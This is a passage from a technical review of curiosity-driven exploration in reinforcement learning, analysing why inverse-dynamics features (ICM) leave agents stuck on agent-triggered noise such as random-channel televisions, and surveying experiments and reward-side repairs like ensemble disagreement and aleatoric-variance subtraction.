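p(a | s, s′) = π(a | s) p(c′ | c, a) p(n′ | n, a) / Σ_b π(b | s) p(c′ | c, b) p(n′ | n, b).

The noise term no longer cancels. It is now evidence about the action, just as the agent's movement is.

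Suppose the agent stands in front of a television with ten channels. "Wait" leaves the channel unchanged, and "press" switches to one of the ten at random, possibly the same one. Neither action moves the agent, and the policy chooses each half the time. Without information about the channel, an inverse model can only guess the action, so its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the model receives the channel before and after the action, any change proves that the agent pressed. If the channel is the same, the probability of a press is only 1/11. The expected loss falls to about 0.17, so training pushes φ to encode the channel.

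Pathak and colleagues' "no incentive" argument covers only things the agent's actions do not influence. They draw a broader conclusion from it, that the agent will get no reward for reaching states that are "inherently unpredictable". A randomly chosen channel is inherently unpredictable, but the agent's actions do influence it.

Besides televisions, such noise can come from robot motors that respond imprecisely to commands, an example Pathak and colleagues mention. Suppose a gripper moves one cell forward in 80% of attempts and stays put in the rest. The inverse model needs the gripper's position, so φ has to encode it, and the forward model can never predict with certainty where the gripper will end up.

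### Controllable and predictable

Whether the agent's actions change something and whether anyone could predict the result are separate questions.

| | Predictable | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's actions change it | a door that the agent opens | a channel that a button picks at random |
| The agent's actions do not change it | a clock | static |

Training an inverse model favours features that the agent can influence, whereas a reward for prediction error needs features that leave out anything unpredictable. Both requirements exclude static, which the agent can neither influence nor predict. They conflict when the agent's action switches to a random channel, because the agent causes the change but cannot predict which channel will appear. *CIG* likewise describes its own distractors as controllable but unpredictable.

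The conflict also shows up in the uncertainty about the next channel, n′, which has two parts:

H(n′ | n) = I(a; n′ | n) + H(n′ | n, a).

The left-hand side is the entropy of the next channel for someone who does not know the action. The first term on the right is the mutual information between the action and the next channel, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. For the ten-channel television, with natural logarithms, the values are 1.68 = 0.53 + 1.15. Knowing the channel lowers the inverse loss by 0.53, apart from rounding. The 1.15 is pure chance, and a φ that encodes the channel to get the 0.53 reduction also lets in this randomness.

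Sometimes φ can separate what the agent controls from the noise it triggers. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) describe a machine with an alarm that may ring one day. The agent's first action permanently selects one of two modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then switches the display off. Play leaves the display on, showing a digit that the agent sets with a button and a colour set by a coin toss. The agent learns nothing from the display because it knows the display's rule from the start. Viteri and colleagues proved that only policies that always choose play maximise two rewards for surprising observations, however heavily the agent discounts the future. The same is true of a reward for empowerment, which measures how much the agent's actions can influence what it observes. Play earns the surprise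 rewards through the random colour and the empowerment reward through the digit that the agent controls.

Inverse-dynamics features could filter out the noise in this display. The digit is enough to identify the button, so φ can drop the colour, and the forward model can predict the digit from the action. The random-channel television can't be separated into a predictable part and a random part in this way, because the picture that reveals the button press is itself chosen at random.

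*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) points out that any environment can be rewritten so that all its randomness comes from a hidden variable that nothing influences. For the television, this variable could be a ten-sided die that rolls out of sight at every step, with a button that copies the latest roll onto the screen. The agent has no effect on the die, so in this sense it doesn't control the noise, but φ receives a roll only as the result of a press.

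### The reward for pressing the button

How much reward the button brings follows from ICM's formulas under some simplifying assumptions. The calculation is a derivation, not a published result.

Suppose φ encodes one picture at a time. A single picture doesn't show whether the channel has just changed, so the inverse model can detect a press only by comparing two codes. Different channels therefore need different codes. The simplest choice is a one-hot code, with one feature per channel that is 1 when that channel is showing and 0 otherwise. If each press picks one of m equally likely channels, it changes the channel, and so can be detected, with probability 1 − 1/m.

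The forward model knows that the agent pressed, but not which channel will come up. Its best prediction is 1/m for every feature. It then misses the feature that turns out to be 1 by 1 − 1/m and each of the others by 1/m, so the squared error is

(1 − 1/m)² + (m − 1)(1/m)² = 1 − 1/m.

The irreducible error equals the probability of detecting the press. The two also match for coarser codes. If φ sorts ten channels into two groups of five and encodes only the group, both are one half. Every improvement in detecting presses therefore adds an equal amount of irreducible error.

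ICM's reward is half the squared error when η is 1. The last column of the table gives the total discounted reward for pressing forever, with a discount factor of 0.99. Each reward counts for 1% less than it would have one step earlier, so the total is a hundred times the reward for one press.

| Channels | Chance of detecting a press | Average reward per press | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
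| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 25 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 45 |
| Very many | almost 1 | almost 0.5 | almost 50 |

A television with two channels can give an ICM agent half of the largest possible reward, so even a limited number of pictures can trap it.

If the agent enters a new room and the forward model confidently predicts the wrong one-hot code on the first step inside, the squared error is 2 and the reward is 1, more than twice the average for a press. As in the corridor example, the reward then falls to a quarter of its previous value with each further step, so the discounted total is 1.33, however long the agent stays. Three presses of the ten-channel button bring slightly more than that on average, while it takes six presses of the two-channel button to exceed it. To match the ten-channel television, the agent would have to find a completely new room about every three steps.

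If the button works only in front of the television, distance matters too. A new room right next to the ten-channel television is barely worth visiting, because going in and coming back takes two steps, in which the agent could have earned a reward of 0.9 by pressing the button. If the room is one familiar step farther away, the round trip takes four steps, in which pressing would have earned 1.8, so the agent does better by staying. It can therefore leave most of a building unexplored, even though every new room would at first be more surprising than the television.

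### What the numbers assume

The inverse loss does not determine the scale of the features. If all the features shrink together, the rewards for the television and the room shrink by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The ratio changes if one kind of feature shrinks more than the other.

Normalisation can also alter the balance. Burda and colleagues' encoder for the nine-room maze used batch normalisation, which rescales each feature by how much it varies across a batch of training data. If this gave every channel feature a variance of 1 while the agent pressed constantly, the squared error would be m instead of 1 − 1/m. Ten channels would then bring 5 per press rather than 0.45, though the room features would change scale too.

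The size of the reward also depends on the one-hot code. A single feature that placed the ten channels at equal intervals between 0 and 1 would distinguish them just as well, but its variance is about 0.10, so the reward would be only 0.05 per press. Any code that distinguishes the channels leaves some irreducible error.

The weakest assumption is that φ encodes one picture at a time. Pathak and colleagues and Burda and colleagues both gave it a stack of the latest four frames, so φ could encode from a single input whether the channel had just changed. A single feature recording that change would be as useful to the inverse model for identifying the press as a full channel code. It would also be easier to predict, because the only uncertainty after a press is whether the same channel came up again. With m channels, the irreducible squared error is (1/m)(1 − 1/m), which is 0.25 for two channels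 and 0.09 for ten.

So ICM could in principle largely avoid being distracted by a television with many channels. But the inverse loss is no lower for this simpler feature than for the channel code, since both identify the action equally well. A network that detects change by subtracting one frame from the next will also tend to produce different outputs for different pairs of pictures, and those differences are also random.

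### When the noise appears only after the action

In some tests, the noise appears only when the agent triggers it. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* uses a version of MiniGrid in which the "done" action fills about half of the next observation with random values and does nothing else.

Here the inverse model can identify the action from a single feature that is 1 when noise is on the screen and 0 otherwise, so φ does not need to encode the content of the noise. The forward model receives the action as input, so it can predict this feature perfectly, and the reward for pressing falls to zero. If φ kept only what the inverse model needs, the agent would largely stop getting stuck at this television.

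Noise may still attract real agents, because φ usually keeps more than that. An encoder detects noise by responding to it, and its responses will probably vary from one random pattern to the next. Suppose that 20 of ICM's 288 features are 0 on a clear screen and average 1 on a noisy one, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The inverse model can easily distinguish the two kinds of screen, so the variation hardly affects its loss. But the forward model cannot predict the variation, so its squared error averages at least 20 × 0.04 = 0.8. The resulting reward of 0.4 is nearly as large as the reward for the ten-channel button. Averaging the responses over many pixels would make them steadier, but this would barely reduce the inverse loss.

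The noise also hides the agent's surroundings. Suppose it covers the whole view and φ removes it perfectly. On the next step the view is clear again, and the forward model has to predict its features without any information about where the agent was. If the agent could be in any of 20 equally likely places, each with its own one-hot code, the average squared error is at least 0.95 and the average reward is about 0.48. A stricter filter would not help, because the missing information is about the agent's location, which φ is supposed to encode.

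This second source of reward has limits. If the agent always presses in the same place, the forward model learns to predict that place, so the agent has to move between presses to keep earning the reward. Noise over half the view hides less than noise over all of it. ICM's stack of frames also limits the reward, since the agent would have to press four times in a row to cover every frame with noise. A module with a longer memory, like the one Azar and colleagues used, could retain information about where the agent was.

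### The forward loss pulls the other way

If the forward loss's gradient reaches the encoder, the inverse loss pushes the encoder to represent the channel, while the forward loss pushes it not to. The ten-channel example shows how strong each effect is when the agent presses half the time.

Encoding the channel lowers the inverse loss by 0.53. It raises the forward loss by 0.45 on presses and does not change it on waits, so the average increase is 0.225. At the published β of 0.2, the weighted decrease is 0.8 × 0.53 = 0.42 and the weighted increase is 0.2 × 0.225 = 0.045. The decrease is about nine times the increase, so the channel stays in φ.

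The result can reverse with other weights. If the ratio of 0.96 in Savinov and colleagues' DeepMind Lab experiments is β, encoding the channel there would reduce the loss by 0.02 but add 0.22 to it, so a φ that ignored the channel would have the lower loss.

The balance also shifts as the agent's behaviour changes. Suppose the television's reward has led the agent to press 97% of the time. An inverse model can then predict "press" and nearly always be right, so the channel adds little information. At β = 0.2, the weighted benefit of encoding the channel drops to about 0.05, while the penalty rises to 0.09. In principle, φ could now stop encoding the channel, which would remove the reward for pressing. The agent would then press less often, making the channel useful to the inverse model again. This could produce a cycle in which pressing repeatedly rises and falls, though the arithmetic can't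 show whether that would happen in training.

The encoder can also keep the channel but shrink its code without raising the inverse loss. The forward loss should shrink the channel code more than the code for rooms, because the prediction error persists for the television but has already faded for a familiar room. That would weaken the trap without removing it.

None of this applies to the code that Burda and colleagues released, where only the inverse loss shapes φ.

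### A reward on demand

Burda and colleagues warned that entropy remains as a reward even with a perfect forward model. Jarrett and colleagues write this entropy as H[Xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, aₜ], the uncertainty left after the action is known. Telling the forward model that the agent pressed the button therefore does not solve the problem. If the reward is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the outcome, each press of a fair m-channel button gives an average reward of ln m, or 0.69 for two channels and 2.30 for ten. Unlike the squared error of a one-hot code, this reward grows without limit as channels are added.

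In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) divide the expected squared error into noise in the outcome, bias in the model, and variance due to the particular data it was trained on. They argue that a curious agent should seek out the variance, because more experience would reduce it. After enough presses of the one-hot television, the bias and variance are gone, and the remaining error of 1 − 1/m is all noise.

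Burda and colleagues add that when the agent is the source of the randomness, "it can reward itself without making any actual progress". This is easiest when the button works from anywhere, because the agent can start collecting the reward at its first step.

With four ordinary actions and a button, an agent that acts at random presses the button once every five steps on average. The ten-channel television therefore gives it an average reward of 0.09 per step before it has learned anything. Finding the vest in Doom takes hundreds of well-chosen steps, so the agent is likely to learn to press the button long before it learns the task.

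*BAMDP Shaping* includes a small demonstration that resembles the two-channel case. The environment has eight states in a row, numbered 0 to 7, with the task's reward in state 7. The agent can go left, go right or watch television. In states 1 and 2, watching sends the agent to one of those two states at random. In the other states, watching does nothing. The forward model predicts whichever outcome has occurred most often so far, so it is wrong half the time on these random transitions, no matter how much experience it is trained on.

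The reward for a wrong prediction is η/2, so the reward for watching averages η/4, the same as for the two-channel button. When η was 4 or more, the agent reliably learned to keep watching instead of collecting the reward in state 7. This experiment had no encoder, so it tests the prediction-error reward and not the features.

*BAMDP Shaping* calls this a "reward-hacking" policy. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, compares Burda and colleagues' television with wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own reward channel. Both give the agent a source of reward that does nothing for the task. But *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) reserves the term for interference with how a reward is computed or observed. By that definition, an ICM agent that keeps pressing the button is not wireheading, because it maximises the reward its designers specified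 without changing how that reward is calculated.

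## Experiments in which the agent can trigger the noise

The derivation for the ten-channel television predicts that an ICM agent will keep pressing the button and leave much of its surroundings unexplored. Apart from Raileanu and Rocktäschel's colour-changing ball, the evidence comes mainly from five studies published between 2018 and 2026. The kind of noise varies widely across these studies, and in some of them the agent can also earn a task reward that might draw it away from the noise.

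### A television with a remote control

Burda and colleagues implemented the thought experiment by putting a television in a nine-room maze. The agent starts in the room farthest from the goal and can move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, do nothing, or change the television to a random channel. It receives +1 for reaching the goal, plus a curiosity reward computed using either inverse-dynamics or random features.

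The television slowed learning drastically with both kinds of features. Some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently if training ran long enough. Savinov and colleagues later wrote that the agent in this maze "learns to switch channels forever", which overstates the result.

Each learning curve averages three runs, so an intermediate average could come from one run that always reaches the goal and another that never does. Burda and colleagues plotted the reward from the goal but not the time agents spent changing channels, so the strength of the attraction is unknown. An extra useless action would slow any agent a little, but probably not drastically.

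The comparison with random features is valuable because the other studies of triggered noise lack it. The television also slowed agents with random encoders, even though no inverse loss trains those encoders to represent the channel. The result therefore shows that training on actions gave no obvious protection, but not that it caused the problem.

The reward at the goal may explain why some agents escaped the television. PPO policies keep some randomness, so even an agent that mostly changes channels will occasionally wander off. If it reaches the goal a few times, the reward there can compete with the curiosity reward from the television.

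### Firing until the ammunition runs out

DeepMind Lab's standard actions include a less obvious way for the agent to trigger distracting changes in the picture. Besides eight ways of moving and turning, the agent can fire a weapon, which changes the picture but doesn't help it find the goal. Savinov and colleagues had not chosen this action as a distraction, but they saw their trained ICM agents in the harder mazes fire until they ran out of ammunition.

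It isn't clear how much of a shot's appearance is random. The forward model may have been too weak to predict it, which would have the same effect on the reward as randomness would. Firing also can't occupy the agent for as long as a television can, because the ammunition runs out.

The agent's habit of triggering the noise did limited harm when a task reward was available. In a maze where doors lengthened the route, ICM scored 2.7 and PPO alone scored 1.5. In two tasks with frequent rewards, ICM scored slightly lower than PPO alone, with 20.9 against 22.8 and 9.39 against 9.41.

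Savinov and colleagues then removed the task reward to test how much of the maze each agent would cover out of curiosity alone. They measured coverage with the grid oracle's reward for entering new cells. The table shows averages over 30 runs.

| Agent | All actions | Without the fire action |
|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 191 | 217 |
| ICM | 72 | 87 |
| Grid oracle | 796 | 795 |

Without any reward, PPO alone acts more or less at random. ICM covered only 38% as much ground as PPO alone. Its coverage rose early in training and then fell, and its firing became even more prominent than in the mazes with goals.

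Savinov and colleagues conclude that ICM's curiosity reward runs out very quickly, but that can't be the whole explanation. An agent with no reward left should drift back towards random actions and cover about as much ground as PPO alone. ICM covered far less, so something was probably still keeping the agent in place.

Firing accounts for little of this. When Savinov and colleagues removed the fire action, ICM still covered only 40% as much ground as PPO alone. ICM's score rose by 15 points, but PPO's rose by 26, so ICM's improvement may come merely from having one fewer useless action.

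After watching the videos, the researchers suspected that the agent stays near walls with varied textures because turning there changes its view the most. Every episode has new textures, so the forward model can't predict what will appear at the edge of the view. The turn itself isn't random, since the texture was already there. But if the forward model receives only the current view, it has no record of a texture the agent has turned away from, so it can make a large prediction error each time the agent repeats the turn.

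Inverse-dynamics features probably encode the wall's texture, because its movement across the view shows which way the agent turned. The wall would then have the same role as the Brownian object in Azar and colleagues' five-room world. Nobody examined the features, so this is an inference, but it would explain why removing the obvious trigger changed so little.

### Photographs in place of the game

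*Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders* have no action that triggers noise, so *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* added one. It replaces the next frame with tiled grayscale copies of a random photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small pictures of animals and vehicles. When the agent chooses this action, the game receives the first action on its usual list.

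The agents learned from curiosity alone, and the researchers used the game's own reward only to measure progress. In *Mario*, that reward is equivalent to the distance covered. The researchers ran each method five times, using Burda and colleagues' code with its default settings for inverse-dynamics curiosity.

Without the extra action, inverse-dynamics curiosity did better than curiosity about pixels in both games. When the agents had the extra action, they got stuck on the photographs in both games. The group also tried static in *Mario*, with every pixel chosen at random, and reported that only their own method avoided catastrophic failure.

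In Pathak and colleagues' Doom test, by contrast, ICM handled white noise that the agent could not influence. The comparison is loose because the *Mario* static filled the whole frame, while the Doom noise covered 40% of it, and the Doom agent had a vest to find. Still, ICM evidently cannot handle white noise in every case where the agent can trigger it.

The incentive to identify actions does not fully explain this failure. A single feature is enough to recognise the extra action, as in the MiniGrid test where the "done" action fills half the view with noise, so φ need not encode which photograph appeared. More likely, the encoder responded differently to different photographs, and the losses in Burda and colleagues' code did not remove those differences.

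### A trap that was already in the game

Burda and colleagues built their television because they "did not observe this effect" in games. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found what looks like a counterexample in *Bank Heist*, an Atari game in which the player drives a getaway car through mazes and robs banks. The car can leave a maze through the side of the screen, and the banks move each time it leaves or enters.

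In an Atari game, an agent trained only on inverse-dynamics curiosity learned to drive in and out of a maze repeatedly while dropping dynamite. Mavor-Parker and colleagues argue that the forward model can't predict where the banks will reappear or when the dynamite will explode. Atari games are largely deterministic, so this unpredictability may come from information the screen doesn't show rather than from chance.

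They measured exploration by the average number of maze pixels the car crossed per episode. Coverage rose at first, then fell sharply while the agent's score in the game was rising. The two are connected because a bank sometimes reappears on top of the car, so the agent earns points without having to look for it.

Burda and colleagues judged their Atari agents mainly by score, and an agent caught in this loop scores well. They also watched videos of the agents, which may have shown the loop. The published version of the *Bank Heist* study cites Pathak and colleagues' 2017 paper as the source of the video in which the behaviour was noticed, but those experiments covered only Doom and *Mario*. Burda and colleagues released videos of their agents in every environment, so the video more likely comes from their 2018 study.

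This one game makes "did not observe" weaker evidence than it seemed, and it gives us less reason to treat a good Atari score as a sign of exploration. It doesn't show that such traps are common.

*Bank Heist* is also the best evidence that inverse-dynamics features can make an agent more vulnerable than other features do. Most of the other curiosity methods seemed relatively unaffected by the trap, although they didn't explore especially well. Dynamite and banks take up little of the screen, so they may add only a small amount to an error measured over all pixels. But a stick of dynamite behind the car shows that the agent has just dropped it, so inverse-dynamics training strongly favors a φ that represents the dynamite.

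An agent can use inverse-dynamics features without getting stuck in a loop of triggering the noise. When Mavor-Parker and colleagues kept the features but subtracted predicted noise from the reward, the agent no longer got stuck.

### Random numbers in MountainCar

The clearest figures come from Hou and colleagues, who used a continuous version of MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Each observation is two numbers, the car's position and velocity, and the action is the force of the engine. They replaced the usual reward with three reward points in random places.

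In the noisy version, the agent chooses a second number along with the force. Whenever that number is above zero, the car freezes and the agent sees two random numbers between −1 and 1 instead of the car's state. Hou and colleagues divided the possible states into 100 bins and counted how many bins the agent visited during training, over five runs.

When noise was added, coverage with inverse-dynamics curiosity (ICM) fell from 90.9% to 12.8%, a relative drop of 85.9% and the largest among the seven methods compared. The method went from practically tied for first place to narrowly last. A poor implementation is unlikely to explain the drop, because ICM also did well in the same study's noise-free MiniGrid test, a maze with deadly lava.

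The freeze makes this an unusually harsh test. An agent that changes a television's channel loses one step, but here an agent that keeps the noise on can't visit any new state. Even an agent that ignores the noise will freeze the car about half the time at first if it chooses the second number at random. The freeze affects every method, and the most robust one lost only about an eighth of its coverage, so the freeze alone probably accounts for little of the 85.9%.

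The noise is also much larger than the real signal. In the standard version of MountainCar, the car's speed never exceeds 0.07, and its position changes by at most 0.07 per step. Even a forward model that predicted no change would rarely have a squared error above 0.01 on a real step. For two random numbers between −1 and 1, the best prediction is zero for both, which leaves an average squared error of 2/3. When the error is measured on raw observations, the noise therefore gives, on average, at least sixty times as much reward as almost any real movement.

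Training φ to recognise the force may widen this gap. The engine can change the car's velocity by at most 0.0015 in one step, so φ has to respond strongly to tiny differences in velocity. A random velocity between −1 and 1 will then move the features far from their usual values.

φ also cannot ignore the part of the observation that contains the noise. In Doom, the static had its own region of the screen, but here the noise replaces the two numbers that normally show the car's position and velocity. When the noise stops, the forward model also has to predict the car's real state from two numbers that contain no information about it.

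### Colours on demand

*CIG* (May 2026) tests ICM and E3B on five tasks in which the agent can change colours in its surroundings at will. The agents received no task reward and ran five times on each task. In the three MiniGrid tasks, they had to pass through seven rooms, fetch a key to reach an object behind a locked door, or get past doors that were both locked and blocked. The experimenters counted how often an agent happened to complete the task while exploring.

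The "drop" action served as the remote control. In the two tasks with locked doors, it changed the floor in view to new random colours. In the seven-room task, it changed the colour of an orb. The colours stayed fixed until the agent used the action again.

ICM and E3B fell to nearly zero successes on all three tasks. Agents rewarded for disagreement among several forward models still completed the tasks, so the noise had not made them impossible.

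In these tasks, the inverse model can lower its loss if φ records the noise. When the agent is carrying nothing and faces an empty tile, four of its seven actions (pick up, drop, toggle and done) normally leave the view unchanged. If the agent uses them equally often, the model can only guess among the four, so its loss is ln 4, or 1.39. If every drop visibly changes the colours, the model can recognise that action and has to guess only among the other three, so its average loss over the four actions falls to 0.82.

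The orb's small size should not protect the agent from distraction, because φ encodes whatever helps to identify actions, however few pixels it occupies. The near-zero result in the seven-room task fits this. But methods without inverse-dynamics features also failed there, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the features from the effect of rewarding novelty or error.

In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to learn to walk before it can explore. All the walls change colour whenever one of the numbers in its action exceeds a threshold. Without this noise, ICM explored the maze about as well as one of the two methods based on model disagreement. With it, ICM's coverage stayed at or near its starting level.

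E3B also stalled in noisy AntMaze, but it had already stalled early in the clean version, so the noise is not the main reason. The agents were trained with DreamerV2, which learns a model of the environment and improves the policy on 15-step sequences generated by that model. This setup limited E3B's bonus throughout, because E3B compared each step only with earlier steps in the same sequence. If noise varies in many directions, 15 steps are too few to cover them, so the noise looks new in every sequence.

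In DreamerV2, ICM worked with the learned model's internal states instead of images, but its settings came from the original paper without further tuning. ICM still did well in two noise-free tasks, AntMaze and a button puzzle, which suggests that the different input and untuned settings did not severely weaken it.

The puzzle is the exception to the pattern. A robot arm presses buttons in a 3 × 3 grid, and each press switches that button and its direct neighbours on or off. In the noisy version, pressing the centre button also gives the robot random new colours. The experimenters measured coverage as the number of the 512 possible on-off combinations that the agent reached. ICM was among the best methods in the clean version, and the noise reduced its coverage only moderately.

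Two differences from the other tasks could explain this. The arm has to travel to the centre button and press it, so the agent can't get new colours at every step. The robot's colours also add little information about its actions, because the arm's movement already shows what it did and the buttons show the result, so the inverse loss does little to make φ encode the colours. Since some methods without inverse-dynamics features also performed fairly well, the steps needed to press the button may be the more important difference.

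### Which kinds of noise fit the explanation

According to the Bayes argument, the features φ encode triggered noise because it helps to identify the action. The table compares the designs by whether their noise helps in this way.

| Noise | Does φ need it to recognise the action? | Effect on inverse-dynamics curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Television channel in the Unity maze | yes, unless φ records only that the picture changed | much slower learning |
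| Wall textures in DeepMind Lab | probably, as a sign of turning | less coverage than random actions |
| Photographs in *Mario* and *Space Invaders* | no, one feature for "photograph" is enough | stuck in both games |
| Banks and dynamite in *Bank Heist* | dynamite yes, banks less clearly | loops in and out of the maze |
| Random numbers in MountainCar | no, but they replace numbers that φ needs | coverage falls from 90.9% to 12.8% |
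| Floor and orb colours in MiniGrid | yes, unless φ records only that they changed | almost no successes |
| Wall colours in AntMaze | yes, for one part of the action | coverage stalls |
| Robot colours in the button puzzle | hardly | moderate loss |

The results with the television, the MiniGrid colours and the walls in AntMaze fit the argument best. The mild result in the button puzzle is also consistent with the argument, because the noise there reveals almost nothing. In principle, φ could have filtered out the television pictures and the MiniGrid colours by recording only that something had changed, since Burda and colleagues' stack of frames and DreamerV2's internal state both contain information about earlier images. The results suggest that training did not find this solution, or that φ kept the pictures and colours as well.

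The photographs fit the argument less well, because ICM got stuck on them even though φ could have identified the action without encoding their content. A filter can therefore fail both when the inverse loss rewards encoding the noise and when it neither rewards nor penalises doing so. The wall textures are a different kind of exception, because they can hold an agent's attention without a trigger or any randomness during the episode.

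The randomised television in DeepMind Lab is the only test that ran ICM on the same static with and without a trigger, and its result is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that the trigger is decisive. ICM's scores were almost the same in both cases, when they should have been clearly worse with the trigger. The test's unusual weighting of the losses may be responsible. If the forward loss reached the encoder, dropping the static from φ may have reduced the combined loss more than using it to recognise the action.

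## Repairs to the features and repairs to the reward

One way to stop an ICM agent from pressing the random-channel button forever is to change what φ records, and the other is to change how the agent turns its predictions into a reward. Most work on φ has tried to identify more accurately what the agent controls. That helps with some of the problems described earlier, such as features that overlook the boxes an agent has moved, but it can't help with the button, because the agent does control when the channel changes.

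### A perfect test of control still keeps the channel

An inverse model detects control only indirectly, because it favours whatever helps to identify the action. Liu and colleagues' comparison of ordinary runs with random ones tests control more directly, because it intervenes on the actions. An inverse model can wrongly treat a distractor as controllable when the distractor only shares a hidden cause with the policy, but such a distractor should not pass this test.

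The controlled-effects network in Mohamed's thesis is modeled on how people assign blame. It compares the world the agent observes with a "normal" world and attributes the difference to the agent. The network is an autoencoder that splits each observation into two codes, one for the normal world and one for what the agent has changed. A box the agent has pushed belongs in the second code even if the agent's own movement is enough to identify the action. In an empty grid, agents rewarded using the second code spread their visits over many cells, while agents with inverse-dynamics features tended to stay near corners and walls.

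Both tests correctly detect that the agent changes the television's channel, so they keep the channel in the features, which is the wrong result for curiosity. If the agent had left the button alone, the screen would still show the old channel, so the new picture goes into the code for what the agent has changed. In an interventional test, the channel changes in runs where the agent presses at random and never changes in runs where it doesn't press. A test that measured only how often each channel appears might miss this, because all ten are equally common either way, and it would then filter out the noise by mistake. Multi-step inverse models also keep the channel, since a picture seen several steps later can still show that the agent pressed.

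Knowing the action reduces the uncertainty about the next channel by 0.53 and leaves 1.15 due to chance. A more accurate test of control would measure the 0.53 better, but it would not remove the trap, which comes from the remaining uncertainty.

If φ instead dropped whatever the forward model can't predict, it would also drop the corridor and the new room that curiosity is supposed to reward, because an untrained forward model can't predict anything. Distinguishing what the model can't predict yet from what it can never predict requires estimating whether more experience would reduce the error. The repairs to the reward all include some form of this estimate.

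The papers do not calculate the reward for a further press. The calculations below assume, as before, that φ gives each of the ten channels its own feature and that the networks have learned everything there is to learn.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

In 2019, Deepak Pathak, Dhiraj Gandhi and Abhinav Gupta proposed training several forward models at once and rewarding the agent where they disagree. Hou and colleagues write the reward as

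r = Varᵢ[fᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)],

where fᵢ is the prediction of the i-th model. Where data are scarce, the models give different answers because they started from different random weights. With enough data they agree, even about something random, since all of them learn the same average. After training, every model predicts 0.1 for each channel, so the variance is zero and another press brings no reward. The actual outcome doesn't appear in the formula at all, which also spares the agent a reward that jumps about with each throw of the dice.

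The models' predictions take a while to agree on noise, though. Suppose each model is trained on its own n presses and predicts the average of the channel codes in that sample. The expected disagreement is then about 0.9/n, which is 0.09 after ten presses and 0.009 after a hundred. By contrast, a door that always opens the same way can stop earning a curiosity reward after a few visits.

Bhaskara and Wang say that an ensemble takes substantially more computation than a single forward model, because every model has to be trained and queried. Jarrett and colleagues say that ensembles of large networks are hard to train and that their members often converge too early on the same outputs. The reward then disappears even where the models still predict badly.

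### Counting each disagreement once

The reward in *CIG*, short for conditional information gain, starts from the same disagreement but discounts whatever the agent has already probed on the way. The agent plans over imagined sequences of 15 steps. At step t of such a sequence, the reward is

rₜ = log(Kₜₜ + σ²d − kᵀK̃⁻¹k).

Kₜₜ is the disagreement at this step, measured as the models' average squared distance from their mean prediction. The vector k measures how closely this step's pattern of disagreement matches the patterns at earlier steps. K̃ is the matrix of the same comparisons among the earlier steps, with σ²d, the estimated noise per feature times the number of features, added along its diagonal.

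Suppose σ²d is 0.01 and the models disagree by 0.09 about a junction. The reward for the first imagined visit is log 0.10, which is 2.3 above the minimum of log 0.01. If the sequence returns to the junction and the models disagree in the same way, the subtracted term is 0.09²/0.10 = 0.081, so the reward for the second visit is log 0.019, only 0.64 above the minimum. A reward based on plain disagreement would be the same for both visits.

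Once the models agree about the button, Kₜₜ and k are both zero, so a press earns a nonzero reward of log(σ²d). Every other familiar action earns the same reward, and the imagined sequences all have the same length, so the agent has no reason to prefer pressing the button.

*CIG* isolates the effect of the formula fairly well, because Plan2Explore, which uses plain disagreement, has an identical ensemble. In the seven-room MiniGrid task without noise, the new reward led to about ten times as many successes as Plan2Explore's. In the task with blocked doors, also without noise, APT, whose reward uses an estimate of how varied the visited states are, did about twice as well as *CIG*. When colours changed on demand, APT's successes fell to nearly zero, as ICM's did, while both ensemble agents kept succeeding.

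A possible weakness is that σ² is a single number, estimated from the prediction errors on all the training data, so an agent that has collected a lot of noise will have a high σ² everywhere. If σ²d in the example were 0.1 instead of 0.01, the first visit to the junction would earn only 0.64 more than the minimum, rather than 2.3. The noise would make real discoveries harder to distinguish from familiar places, although it wouldn't attract the agent.

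### Subtracting the predicted noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues keep a single forward model and give it a second output. Besides predicting each feature, the network predicts the variance σ̂² of its own error, and the reward is

r = average over features of [(squared error) − η σ̂²].

No one has to tell the network which transitions are noisy. For each feature, training minimises

(squared error) / (2σ̂²) + (λ/2) log σ̂².

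A larger predicted variance reduces the first term but increases the second, and their sum is lowest when σ̂² equals the average squared error divided by λ. With λ and η both set to 1, the predicted variance for a press adds up to 0.9 over the ten channel features. The squared error is also 0.9, whichever channel comes up, so another press earns zero reward.

Some experiments used other values. In *Mario* and *Space Invaders*, η was 2, so a fully learned press would have earned −0.9 before averaging. In MiniGrid, λ was 0.1, which makes the predicted variance settle at ten times the squared error, but Mavor-Parker and colleagues replaced negative rewards with zero there. The negative rewards in the two games gave agents a reason to avoid noise rather than just ignore it. This helps when the noise is a useless television, but could hinder an agent whose only way forward leads past something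 unpredictable.

The method did well in its first tests. In MiniGrid, an action that filled half the view with random values greatly reduced the number of states visited by an agent rewarded for raw prediction error, but hardly affected the corrected agent. In the two games with photographs on demand, the corrected agent did much better than all the others. Without the photographs, it roughly matched uncorrected pixel prediction, and both did worse than inverse-dynamics features, since removing the noise doesn't make pixels a better prediction target.

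*Bank Heist* is the only game in which a repair was added to inverse-dynamics features themselves. Mavor-Parker and colleagues had the forward model predict a mean and a variance for each feature in φ, with λ and η set to 1. The agent stayed out of its dynamite-dropping loop and its car covered more of the maze, but its game score was poor. They attribute the poor score to the loop having been a good source of points. That seems fair, but it leaves maze coverage in this one game as the only evidence for the repair.

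Mavor-Parker and colleagues warn that the variance estimate may be unreliable for observations unlike the training data, so the reward can get worse as the agent moves into new territory, where an accurate estimate matters most. If the network underestimates the noise somewhere, the agent keeps returning and collects data that corrects the estimate. An overestimate in a room that is merely new can persist, because the agent stays away and collects little data there. Randomness in the policy offers some protection, since the agent will sometimes enter the room anyway.

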